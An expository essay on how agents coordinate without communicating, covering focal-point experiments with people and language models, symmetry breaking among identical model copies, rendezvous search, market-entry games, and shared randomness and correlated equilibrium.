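In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) asked some participants to pick an option, others to guess what a randomly chosen partner had picked, and a third group to coordinate with partners they knew were trying to do the same. If matching comes from shared habit alone, the coordinators' answers should look like the pickers'. If it comes from level-k reasoning, coordinators should choose the option that most people guess. If it comes from team reasoning, they may choose an option that few people pick or guess, as long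 as a good rule singles it out.

To compare the groups, researchers use the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If cⱼ of n people chose option j, the index is the sum of cⱼ(cⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). Suppose 50 people split 25, 15 and 10 over three options. The index is then

(25 × 24 + 15 × 14 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 900/2450 ≈ 0.37

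Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised index, which is 1.10 here. A group choosing at random scores about 1, and a group in full agreement has a score equal to the number of options. This group matches only 10% more often than it would by chance, even though half its members gave the same answer.

Bardsley and colleagues ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham, with 14 questions in each. The average normalised scores were as follows.

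| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Nottingham** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, most of the improvement came only when people were trying to match, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham, most of it had already appeared when people were guessing, which fits level-k. For example, one Amsterdam question offered Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed Mannheim, the one city that is not a capital, but 44% chose it when trying to match. A Nottingham question offered Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais is again the only city that is not a capital, but 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose Paris when trying to match.

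Bardsley and colleagues argued that people can tell which kind of reasoning a situation calls for. But both the questions and the participants differed between the two cities, so either could explain the contrast.

In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) are less impressed by people's skill. They gave students in San Diego sets of three options, each with two American presidents and one Chinese city, and varied how famous the options were. The students shuffled cards bearing the options before looking at them, so they could not coordinate by choosing the first one. A separate group had to find the option that was different from the others. The table gives the percentage who chose the city.

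| Options | Guessing | Trying to match | Looking for the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% |

When students chose among Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, two who were trying to match succeeded 33% of the time, which is no better than chance. Two who were told to pick the option that differed from the others gave the same answer 87% of the time. The students could therefore apply a rule that would usually have produced a match, but they mostly didn't use it unless they were told to. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that when people see famous options, they try to guess which one others will find appealing, even when several are equally famous and guessing can't help them choose.

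Guesswork also has support from games between opponents, who have no common goal and so cannot use team reasoning. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) discusses experiments in which one player hides a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A, and the other opens one box. The labels should not matter, and a hider who chooses at random is found 25% of the time. In practice, 37% of hiders used the third box, 46% of seekers opened it, and seekers won 32% of the time. A level-k model reproduces this pattern if its level-0 players favour the boxes that stand out (the two at the ends and the one marked B).

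Later work suggests that people use both kinds of reasoning. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, found that team reasoning was the most common pattern, though some variation remained unexplained. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied what encourages team reasoning in games with three equilibria, two of which differ only in their labels. Suppose two indistinguishable shafts are worth 10 each and a third is worth 9. If the robots each head for a 10, they have an even chance of meeting and average 5, so the best joint rule is to go to the 9. Faillo and colleagues found that people are less inclined to reason this way when the best joint choice pays everyone less than the alternatives, as it does here, and more inclined to when it divides the payoff more equally.

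### A difference of ten cents

Focal points work much less well when players want to match but each prefers to match on a different option. This is no longer a common-interest goal, though it can come very close. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players choose between X and Y. In the unequal versions, matching on X paid player 2 more than player 1, and matching on Y swapped the two amounts.

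| Payoffs for matching | Player 1 chooses X | Player 2 chooses X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make the players do worse than if they had tossed coins, as most chose the option that was better for their partner. With larger differences they failed in the opposite way, with most choosing the option that was better for themselves.

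Level-k reasoning can account for this. Suppose level-0 players choose the option that pays them more with probability p, slightly above one half. A level-1 player who expects this gives way, choosing the option that pays the other player more, if 5p is greater than 5.10(1 − p), which is true for any p above 0.505. If both players are level-1, both give way and they fail to match. If the larger payoff is $6, a level-1 player gives way only if p is above 0.545, and if it is $10, only if p is above 0.667. A value such as p = 0.52 therefore makes level-1 players give way when the payoffs differ by ten cents but not when they differ by a dollar. Two level-2 players also fail to match, because each expects the other to choose as a level-1 player would, and so both make the opposite choice from level-1 players.

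Team reasoning explains this poorly, because X still stands out and the pair's total is the same on X as on Y, so "both choose X" remains a good rule. Perhaps unequal payoffs make people stop thinking as a team. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people choose the salient label more often when the payoffs were equal, but did not change how often they matched when the payoffs were unequal.

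The problem arises for people, firms, and agents with different owners. Robots with one owner can avoid it because they share a single payoff.

### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. In the guess and coordinate versions, they told the model that its partner was another language model. The main analysis combines the results of seven models with downloadable weights: three versions of Llama, two of Qwen, and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

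The combined models matched more often than people when the instruction was simply to pick. When the instruction was to guess or coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly behind on the Nottingham ones. Models from one family matched more often than models from different families, because their answers varied less. The normalised scores for two of the families follow.

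| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Within a family, then, the models did about as well as people or better, even in Nottingham.

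People outscored the models by the most on three Nottingham questions. One asked for a time of the week. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. The third offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as prizes, but these were only labels, since every option earned the same points. People chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5, while the models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71.

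Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly picked or guessed 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. This rule does single out one option, but few people would think of it.

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. One said to choose the option most different from the rest, and another listed four ways an option can stand out. Neither had much effect on the combined models. The third said that the model and its partner were in Nottingham, or Amsterdam, and should choose as people from there would. This raised the combined models' scores to the human level or above in both cities. On the time-of-week question, it led the models to choose Saturday night almost every time and score 4.74 out of 5. It did not help them choose Florida.

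Raising the gpt-oss models' reasoning setting from low to medium or high did not reliably improve their scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option in the list. With high reasoning and the culture prompt, it often answered the question about years with 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. More reasoning can produce more rules for choosing, and each new rule is another chance to differ from the partner. These two models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

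Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which the players' interests partly conflict, as in the game with X and Y. Discs of different values lie on a board, and each of two players assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Two players who claim everything lose 20.8 each over the ten boards, which implies that the discs are worth 104 in total. Pairs of people earned 51.5 between them. A language model paired with people's recorded choices earned about 61, and a simple strategy of giving each disc to the nearer player earned between 66 and 76, depending on which side used it. Distance works well as a focal rule here because it also settles which player should give up each disc.

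A last test used records of 65 missing hikers. A model saw a map of the area around the search's starting point and predicted where searchers had found the hiker. Prompting it to look for places that stand out, such as trail junctions and shorelines, reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. Among 36 hikers found near such a feature, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Rescuers could not sort cases this way, because the model that sorted them had seen where each hiker was found. It is also unclear how much the task involves matching, since a lost hiker may not be trying to guess where searchers will look.

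### Is it reasoning or shared habit?

The pick instruction gives a baseline for answering this, because those following it gain nothing by matching. When people tried to match, their scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both. Most of the models' agreement was therefore present even when they had no reason to match, which suggests that it came from shared habit. On the question about prizes, the models matched slightly more when picking (2.80) than when trying to coordinate (2.71).

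Part of this agreement may just reflect a preference for the first option listed. If a model always chose the first of five options, and the three list orders began with three different options, its 90 answers would split 30–30–30. Its normalised index would be 1.63, slightly below Qwen's 1.77 for picking in Amsterdam. But two such agents would never choose the same option if their lists began with different ones.

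The models took some account of their partners, often justifying their choice of the first option by saying that another language model would probably do the same. This is level-1 reasoning, and it would work if both lists were in the same order. The culture prompt fits either explanation. It raised Qwen's Amsterdam score to 2.80 for coordinating and 2.98 for picking, so the models could benefit without trying to match. Every model in the comparison received the prompt, so it was a kind of prior agreement arranged by whoever wrote it.

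If the only aim is to match, habit works as well as reasoning as long as the partner shares it. To test what happens when the partner may be a person, Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with answers from the larger gpt-oss model. Compared with people alone, the mixed group's coordination score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt cut these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. A prompt recommending the most distinctive option removed the loss in Amsterdam but increased it to 1.04 in Nottingham. On the question about Florida, that prompt led the models to agree almost unanimously on Ontario, the only option outside the United States, so they matched one another better but still failed to match most of the people.

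## Goals that need agents to take different roles

Copies of a language model often make the same choice even when they have no reason to match, which is a problem when a goal needs them to do different things. For example, if two robots both search the left tunnel, they leave the right one unsearched. Getting agents in identical positions to make different choices is called symmetry breaking. Without messages, it is harder than matching, because a rule that every agent follows can guarantee that they match, but can guarantee that they differ only if it refers to something already different about them.

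### Why identical agents stay together

Suppose two robots run the same program, which uses no random numbers. The program is a function f that turns everything a robot has observed so far into an action. If both robots first observe the same thing, x, both take the action f(x). If nothing in the tunnels distinguishes one robot from the other, both then observe the same result. Their histories are still identical, so they take the same action at the second step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. The robots therefore never search different tunnels, whatever function f is.

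Watching each other doesn't help agents take different roles if they start out identical and follow the same deterministic rule. *LoopBench* (2025) tests language models on a version of this problem in which 3, 5 or 11 agents form a ring and each repeatedly chooses one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. If they all start red and follow the rule "switch when your neighbours match you", they all turn blue, then all turn red, and never stop. The benchmark excludes deterministic greedy rules from its comparison because they provably fail on symmetric rings. One of the rules it includes changes an agent's colour with probability 0.3 in each round, so some agents switch while others stay the same.

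Messages alone don't help either, because identical robots send identical messages. If each tells the other to take the left tunnel, they still choose the same tunnel. They can separate only if they have different names, roles, random numbers or observations.

### Ten agents and ten tasks

Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten equally valuable tasks at the same time. A second agent on the same task adds nothing.

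| How the agents choose | Tasks covered on average |
|---|---|
| All run the same program, with no randomness | 1 |
| Each picks a task at random | 6.5 |
| Agent 1 takes task 1, agent 2 takes task 2, and so on | 10 |

When ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, each agent misses a given task with probability 0.9. All ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so at least one covers it about 65% of the time. On average, 3.9 tasks get exactly one agent, 2.6 get several and 3.5 get none. If the agents choose independently using the same probabilities, favouring some tasks can't raise the average number covered, because each extra agent on a popular task is less likely to be the first one there.

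The chance that all ten agents choose different tasks is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general limit. If N agents draw independently from one shared distribution over K targets, they all choose differently with probability at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

which is always below 1. The same agents can match with certainty by putting all the probability on one target.

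Numbering the agents removes the problem, but only if each agent's number matches a different task. If each agent used the last digit of a random serial number, several would share a digit and the average number of tasks covered would fall back to 6.5. As with other rigid roles, nobody takes over task 7 if agent 7 fails.

Differences in what the agents observe can give them different roles, just as numbers can. If ten robots each start beside a different task, each can take the task nearest to it, and together they cover all ten. If they start at independent random places, so that each task is equally likely to be a robot's nearest, they again cover 6.5 on average. If they all start at the tunnel entrance, they may all head for the same task.

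Agents without names can do as well as numbered ones if they can both randomise and send messages. Each announces a long random number, and they take tasks in the order of those numbers. Free messages therefore let agents that could otherwise only randomise cover about 3.5 more tasks, but they don't help agents that are already numbered.

### Two searchers and nobody waiting

Agents may need different roles even when they want to end up in the same place. If two people lose each other in a shopping centre, it helps if one waits while the other searches. If both wait they never meet, and if both search they may keep missing each other. The mathematician Steve Alpern posed a formal version of this problem, now called rendezvous search, in 1976.

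*The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* (Weber, 2009) solves the case of three locations. Two players start at different locations, and at each step a player can stay or move to any other location. They have no shared names for the locations, so they can't agree on a focal point. If they have assigned roles, one stays put and the other visits the remaining two locations in random order. They are equally likely to meet after one step or two, so the average is 1.5 steps.

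Without roles, both players must follow the same strategy. In 1990, Anderson and Weber proposed a strategy that works in blocks of two steps. In each block, a player stays at its starting location with probability 1/3 and otherwise visits the other two in random order, so it has three equally likely plans. The table gives the step at which the players meet for each pair of plans, where 1 and 2 are their starting locations and 3 is the remaining location.

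| | Player 2 visits 2, 2 | Player 2 visits 1, 3 | Player 2 visits 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 visits 1, 1** | no meeting | step 1 | step 2 |
| **Player 1 visits 2, 3** | step 1 | step 2 | no meeting |
| **Player 1 visits 3, 2** | step 2 | no meeting | step 1 |

They meet at the first step with probability 1/3, at the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise start a new block. The expected time E satisfies E = 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (2 + E), which gives E = 2.5. Choosing a location at random at every step takes 3 steps on average, so the block strategy saves half a step, only a third of what assigned roles would save.

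Proving that no shared strategy beats 2.5 took much longer. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026), in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations*, recount that Anderson and Weber's original proof for three locations was flawed. Weber's later proof starts from a table of the meeting times for every pair of movement sequences. A strategy assigns a probability to each sequence, and its expected meeting time is a weighted average of the table's entries. Minimising this average directly is hard because it has many local minima, one of which is choosing at random at every step. Weber constructs a second table whose entries are no larger than the corresponding entries in the first. Its average is a convex function of the probabilities, so any local minimum is the global minimum. That minimum equals the average the Anderson–Weber strategy achieves on the first table. Since every strategy's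 average is at least as high on the first table as on the second, no strategy can beat Anderson–Weber.

The best strategy depends on what the players want to minimise. Under the Anderson–Weber strategy, they have a 1/9 probability of still being apart after four steps. Weber notes that another strategy lowers this to 1/10, though it can't shorten the average time they take to meet.

Cembrano and colleagues prove that the Anderson–Weber strategy is not optimal for any larger number of locations. In their improved strategy, a player whose first two tours began at the same place begins the third there too, and otherwise begins it somewhere new. With four locations and random starting places that may coincide, Anderson–Weber takes 2.5685 steps on average, and the new strategy saves about 0.0009 of a step. Players who agree beforehand on who will wait need only 1.5. For a large number of locations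 n, *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (2020) gives about n/2 steps with such roles, 0.829n with Anderson–Weber and n with random visits. Assigning roles therefore saves far more time than any known refinement of the random strategy.

### How people divide themselves between entering and staying out

Economists have used market-entry games to study symmetry breaking in people. Each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) describes a version in which staying out pays v and entering pays v + r(c − m), where c is the market's capacity, m is the number of entrants and r is a positive constant. Suppose there are 20 players and the capacity is 8. Any outcome with 7 or 8 entrants is a Nash equilibrium, and there are 203,490 such outcomes.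 In the only equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, each enters with probability 7/19. This gives 7.4 entrants on average, but exactly 7 or 8 only about 35% of the time.

When people play such games without feedback, the number of entrants rises steadily with the capacity. Daniel Kahneman, who had run pilot experiments of this kind, wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." But somewhat too many people enter small markets, and too few enter large ones.

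Level-k reasoning offers one explanation of how players take different roles without communicating. Level-1 players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out of a small market. Level-2 players expect the others to be level-1 players who stay out, so they enter. Differences in how far people think ahead can therefore partly substitute for assigned roles. Suppose two people choose between a job worth 3 and a job worth 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. In the symmetric equilibrium, each chooses the better job with probability 3/4, and they choose different jobs 37.5% of the time. If half of all people are level-1 and take the better job, and half are level-2 and leave it to the other person, randomly matched pairs choose different jobs 50% of the time. Copies of one model with the same prompt may all reason to the same depth, in which case they don't get this benefit.

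Most of the experimental evidence comes from repeated play with feedback. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, 1995), groups of 20 played repeatedly and quickly coordinated on the total number of entrants, although individuals followed very different policies. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* also reports individual differences, which did not shrink with practice. *The minority game* (2007) reports a similar pattern in experiments where drivers choose between roads. The average number of drivers on each road is close to equilibrium, but large fluctuations continue to the end.

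Duffy and Hopkins had people play the same game for 100 rounds. When players learned only their own payoffs, they began to split into those who always entered and those who always stayed out only towards the end. Learning how many others had entered made little difference. Players who could see what each individual had done settled much sooner, which the learning models that Duffy and Hopkins considered did not predict. Repetition can turn early accidents into roles, because a person who keeps entering gives the others a reason to stay out. Agents that act only once, or can't observe one another, can't develop roles this way.

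A group can also be close to equilibrium and gain little compared with everyone staying out. The group's total gain is r × m(c − m). With a capacity of 8, this is 16r for 4 entrants, 7r for 7 and zero for 8. In the equilibrium where everyone randomises, the expected gain is zero. The players in these experiments were each trying to increase their own earnings, so their results don't show how well people would divide themselves to advance a common-interest goal.

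### Copies that know they face a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues at McGill University (2026) tested whether copies of a language model can coordinate by reasoning about each other. They ran about 53,000 one-shot games with 13 models. They told each copy that its counterparts were running the same model, and gave it no messages or history. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, are commercial systems hosted by their developers. The other 11 have downloadable weights and 1 to 14 billion parameters.

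The two-player part had seven scored games, most with 2 to 10 actions. In the coordination game, players gain by matching. In the stag hunt, joint cooperation has the highest payoff but is risky. In public goods and the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by leaving the effort to the other. In chicken, each prefers to hold firm, but the result is disastrous if both do. In battle of the sexes, players gain by matching but prefer different matches. In anti-coordination, they gain by choosing different actions.

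Each copy saw the payoff table, had instructions to maximise its own reward, and returned a probability for each action. Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the pair's expected joint payoff, a, and compared it with three benchmarks: the best possible joint payoff O, the worst possible W, and N, the joint payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is lower.

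A score of 1 is therefore the best possible outcome, 0 is the equilibrium outcome and −1 is the worst. In one battle of the sexes game, the players get 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each player's expected payoff is 1.2, so N is 2.4. Two copies score 1 if both choose A, because they get 5 in total, and −1 if each chooses its own favourite, because they get nothing.

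A positive score can be a modest achievement because N comes from the worst such equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for instance, two copies that both play safe score 0 if that is the worst equilibrium, and any better result gets a positive score.

The models did fairly well in games that reward similar behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four games, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in public goods, the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. Two of the small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and public goods. Sinishaw and colleagues connect these results to superrationality, the idea that an agent can predict an identical reasoner by examining its own reasoning, but simple shared habits could also produce many of them.

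Several of the small models failed badly when their copies had to act differently. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. In the simplest two-action version, a score of −0.5 means the copies differ a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for two coin tosses. Each copy could have guaranteed a score of 0 in that game by returning 50% for each action, so the models lost points by putting too much probability on one action. In battle of the sexes, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Most of the small models scored near zero in chicken. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, and the number of actions made little difference.

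The team games had two teams of two or three interchangeable agents. With two actions to choose from, every model scored above zero in a game that rewards agents only if each team reaches a target number. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored highest, at 0.59. Most models scored below zero in several other games, and none scored above zero in the "best shot" game. In that game only the greatest effort counts and effort is penalized, so ideally one agent works and the rest do nothing. With three actions, almost all the scores were negative, and the highest was 0.24.

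Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that a team has too many combinations of actions to reason about. Three agents can divide themselves between two actions in 4 ways and among three actions in 10. But they left the two commercial models out of the team games to save money, so the collapse may be specific to small models.

### Did the player number break the tie?

The two commercial models did well at anti-coordination, which should be hard for identical agents. GPT-5.6 Luna's three low scores were all in other games, so it must have scored at least 0.86 here. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to the lack of any "external signal or player index to break the tie", but they also say they queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those numbers, both copies could follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second",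 which always succeeds.

Judging by the scores, something in the prompts seems to have differed. A pair that always differs scores 1, and a pair that always matches scores −1. If the prompts were identical and the game gave the same score for any two different actions out of k, the copies would differ at most 1 − 1/k of the time, a limit that Yuan and colleagues prove. Their average score would then be at most (1 − 1/k) − 1/k = 1 − 2/k. This is 0 for two actions and 0.8 for ten, and it averages 0.57 over the nine game sizes. GPT-5.6 Luna's average of at least 0.86 is well above that. The payoffs in the real games may be less uniform, which would change the limit somewhat, but probably not enough to raise it to 0.86.

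The commercial models most likely used the player number, or the player's position in the payoff table, to choose different roles. If so, their success is not evidence that copies can take different roles without such a label. The small models presumably saw the same labels and failed to use them. Rerunning the game with identical prompts for both copies would show whether the commercial models needed the labels.

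### From a label to a role

Yuan and colleagues found that labels alone are not enough to make agents take different roles. In one of their tests, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a copy got a ball only if the other didn't choose it at the same time. At temperature 0, where the model always gives its most probable answer, the copies never completed the task, with or without the names Leader and Follower, which don't determine who should take which ball. Raising the temperature sometimes led the copies to choose different balls, but it also made them worse at a second task in which both had to choose the same ball.

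Asking each copy to predict its partner's choice and respond to it didn't solve the problem either. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both take the blue one and collide. Both then revise their predictions in the same way and may collide again. The copies predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time when they had to take different balls, compared with more than 90% when they had to choose the same ball, which they could do without predicting anything.

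Yuan and colleagues instead prompted each copy to decide from the scene whether the team should divide the targets or converge on them, and then to take the role its label implied. Across their full benchmark, this raised the success rate from 71.1% with partner prediction to 99.6%. The copies' similarity now helped, because they tended to divide the work in the same way and needed the label only to choose which part to take.

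*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found a similar result with the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they deadlock and nobody can eat. Five language models, acting simultaneously and without messages, deadlocked in 25% to 90% of episodes. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, so the best model, GPT-5.2, may be no worse than random.

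Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with deadlocks at 90%. A prompt instruction to wait a turn or two at random before picking up a fork eliminated them. So did an instruction for even-numbered philosophers to start with the fork on their right and odd-numbered ones with the fork on their left. One round of messages before each action only reduced deadlocks to 87%, while three rounds eliminated them. This fits the earlier point about identical messages, since the agents had to exchange several messages before small random differences between them could grow into a division of roles.

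### Thirty agents and one branch name

The same conformity appears in less artificial work. In an early version of Anthropic's experiment with agents building a fantasy game, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". They could have chosen almost any name, yet there was a 35% chance that two agents picked at random from the 30 had both used that one. In a writing workshop, agents given no guidance on what to write about titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission" in several separate runs.

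Agents can choose similar projects even when they can talk to each other. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

Conformity does more harm when the agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Competition may explain some of these requests, since each agent was trying to get its own jobs through. But the agents also all chose the same way of competing, and staggered time slots would have avoided most of the requests.

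Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and developers. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

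## Goals that need linked random choices

Independent random choices help agents take different roles but make it harder for them to make the same choice. Some goals need agents to act together while staying unpredictable to an outsider. Agents can do this without messages if they share the outcome of a random draw.

Suppose two agents have to go through the same door. There are two doors, and an opponent blocks one. The opponent knows the agents' strategy but not the results of their random draws. A fixed plan such as "both go left" always fails, because the opponent blocks the left door.

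With private randomness, each agent tosses its own coin, which the other can't see. Suppose agent 1 goes left with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. They succeed with probability pq if the opponent blocks the right door and (1 − p)(1 − q) if it blocks the left, so the opponent blocks whichever door makes success less likely. The product of the two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The smaller one therefore can't exceed 1/4, which is what two fair coins achieve.

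Common randomness is a random outcome that all the agents observe identically. If both agents use the same fair coin flip to choose a door, they succeed half the time, whichever door the opponent blocks. Secret messages wouldn't improve on this. The chance that both go left and the chance that both go right add up to at most 1, so the opponent can always keep their chance of success to at most 1/2.

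Game theorists call the most that a team can guarantee against an opponent using only private randomness its team-maxmin value. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) credits the idea to a 1997 paper by von Stengel and Koller. The disadvantage of lacking common randomness can grow quickly with team size. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) gives the largest possible ratio between what a team can guarantee with common randomness and without it as mⁿ⁻², where n is the number of players, including the opponent, and m is the number of actions each player has. For example, if three agents must all pick the one door out of ten that the opponent leaves open, they succeed one time in 10 with common randomness and one time in 1,000 without it.

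### Arranging a shared coin

Agents can prepare common randomness before they separate. They might toss a coin a hundred times and each take a copy of the results, or start their programs from the same secret random seed. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) describes the general method as a coordination device that randomly draws a joint plan just before play, and each team member then carries out its part. If the agents face an opponent, they have to keep the draw secret. Two robots can use the weather to decide where to meet, but this doesn't help against an opponent who can also observe the weather. The agents also have to use the entries in step, because if one of them skips a coin toss, their later choices will match only half the time.

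When agents have no private observations, common randomness lets them produce any joint pattern of behaviour. *Coordination Capacity* (2009) gives a short proof. The agents use the common randomness to draw one action for each agent from the desired joint distribution, and each agent performs its own. Ten agents could cover ten tasks in a different random order every day. But each agent has to know which action is its own, so common randomness doesn't help identical agents take different roles.

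### Without an opponent, one good plan is enough

Common randomness doesn't help agents advance a common-interest goal if they have no opponent and can agree on a plan beforehand. In the earlier example with two rubble piles, clearing the north pile was worth 10 and clearing the south pile was worth 6. Robots that pick the pile by flipping a shared coin get 8 on average, but they would get 10 by always clearing the north pile.

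The argument works for any such goal in which no agent's action affects what another observes. Once the agents have made their random draws, they follow a fixed plan, so their expected payoff is an average over fixed plans and can't exceed the payoff of the best one. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2017) proves this for both private and common randomness, provided that the draws are independent of the state of the world. A coin correlated with the danger in the north tunnel would be useful because it would give the agents information about that danger.

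The argument fails against an opponent because the opponent responds to the strategy as a whole. Neither "both go left" nor "both go right" guarantees anything, but choosing between them with a single coin toss guarantees 1/2.

### Correlated equilibrium

Linked random choices can also help agents whose interests partly conflict. Suppose two robots with different owners meet at a narrow passage, and each can give way or press on. The table lists robot 1's payoff first, then robot 2's.

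| | Robot 2 gives way | Robot 2 presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Robot 1 presses on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the equilibrium where both robots randomise privately, each presses on with probability 1/3 and earns 4.67 on average. If they use a shared coin to decide who goes first, each averages 4.5. They do better if a mediator picks one of the three cells other than the collision, with equal probability, and tells each robot only its own action. Each then averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

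Neither robot gains by disobeying. A robot told to press on knows that the other will give way, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by giving way. A robot told to give way knows only that the other is equally likely to give way or press on. It averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and would average (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by pressing on.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 and called it correlated equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over joint actions in which an agent told only its own part can't gain by deviating while the others obey. The mediator doesn't need to be present when the robots act, since it could hand out sealed envelopes beforehand. But the advice has to stay private, because a robot that knew both had been told to give way would press on and take the 7.

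### Imperfect copies of a coin

Agents that didn't prepare a list might look for a shared source of randomness in their surroundings. Two robots could both measure tremors in the rock and turn them into random bits, but their readings wouldn't always match. Suppose each robot gets a long sequence of fair bits, and at each position the two robots' bits differ with probability 5%, independently of the other positions. If each robot uses only its first bit, they agree 95% of the time, and the obvious ways of using more bits make them agree less often.

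| How each robot produces one fair bit | How often the robots agree |
|---|---|
| Takes its first bit | 95.0% |
| Checks whether its first two bits are equal | 90.5% |
| Takes the majority of its first three bits | 92.9% |
| Takes the majority of a very large number of bits | 85.6% |

Averaging usually removes errors because all the measurements are of the same quantity. Here each position is a new coin toss, so there is no underlying value to recover, and a single mismatch can change the result of a close vote.

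No other method beats 95% either. Hans Witsenhausen, the control theorist behind the counterexample mentioned earlier, established the limit in 1975 using a quantity called maximal correlation. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, define it as the highest correlation obtainable by applying any function f to one agent's observation X and any function g to the other's observation Y:

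ρₘ(X; Y) = max over f and g of corr(f(X), g(Y))

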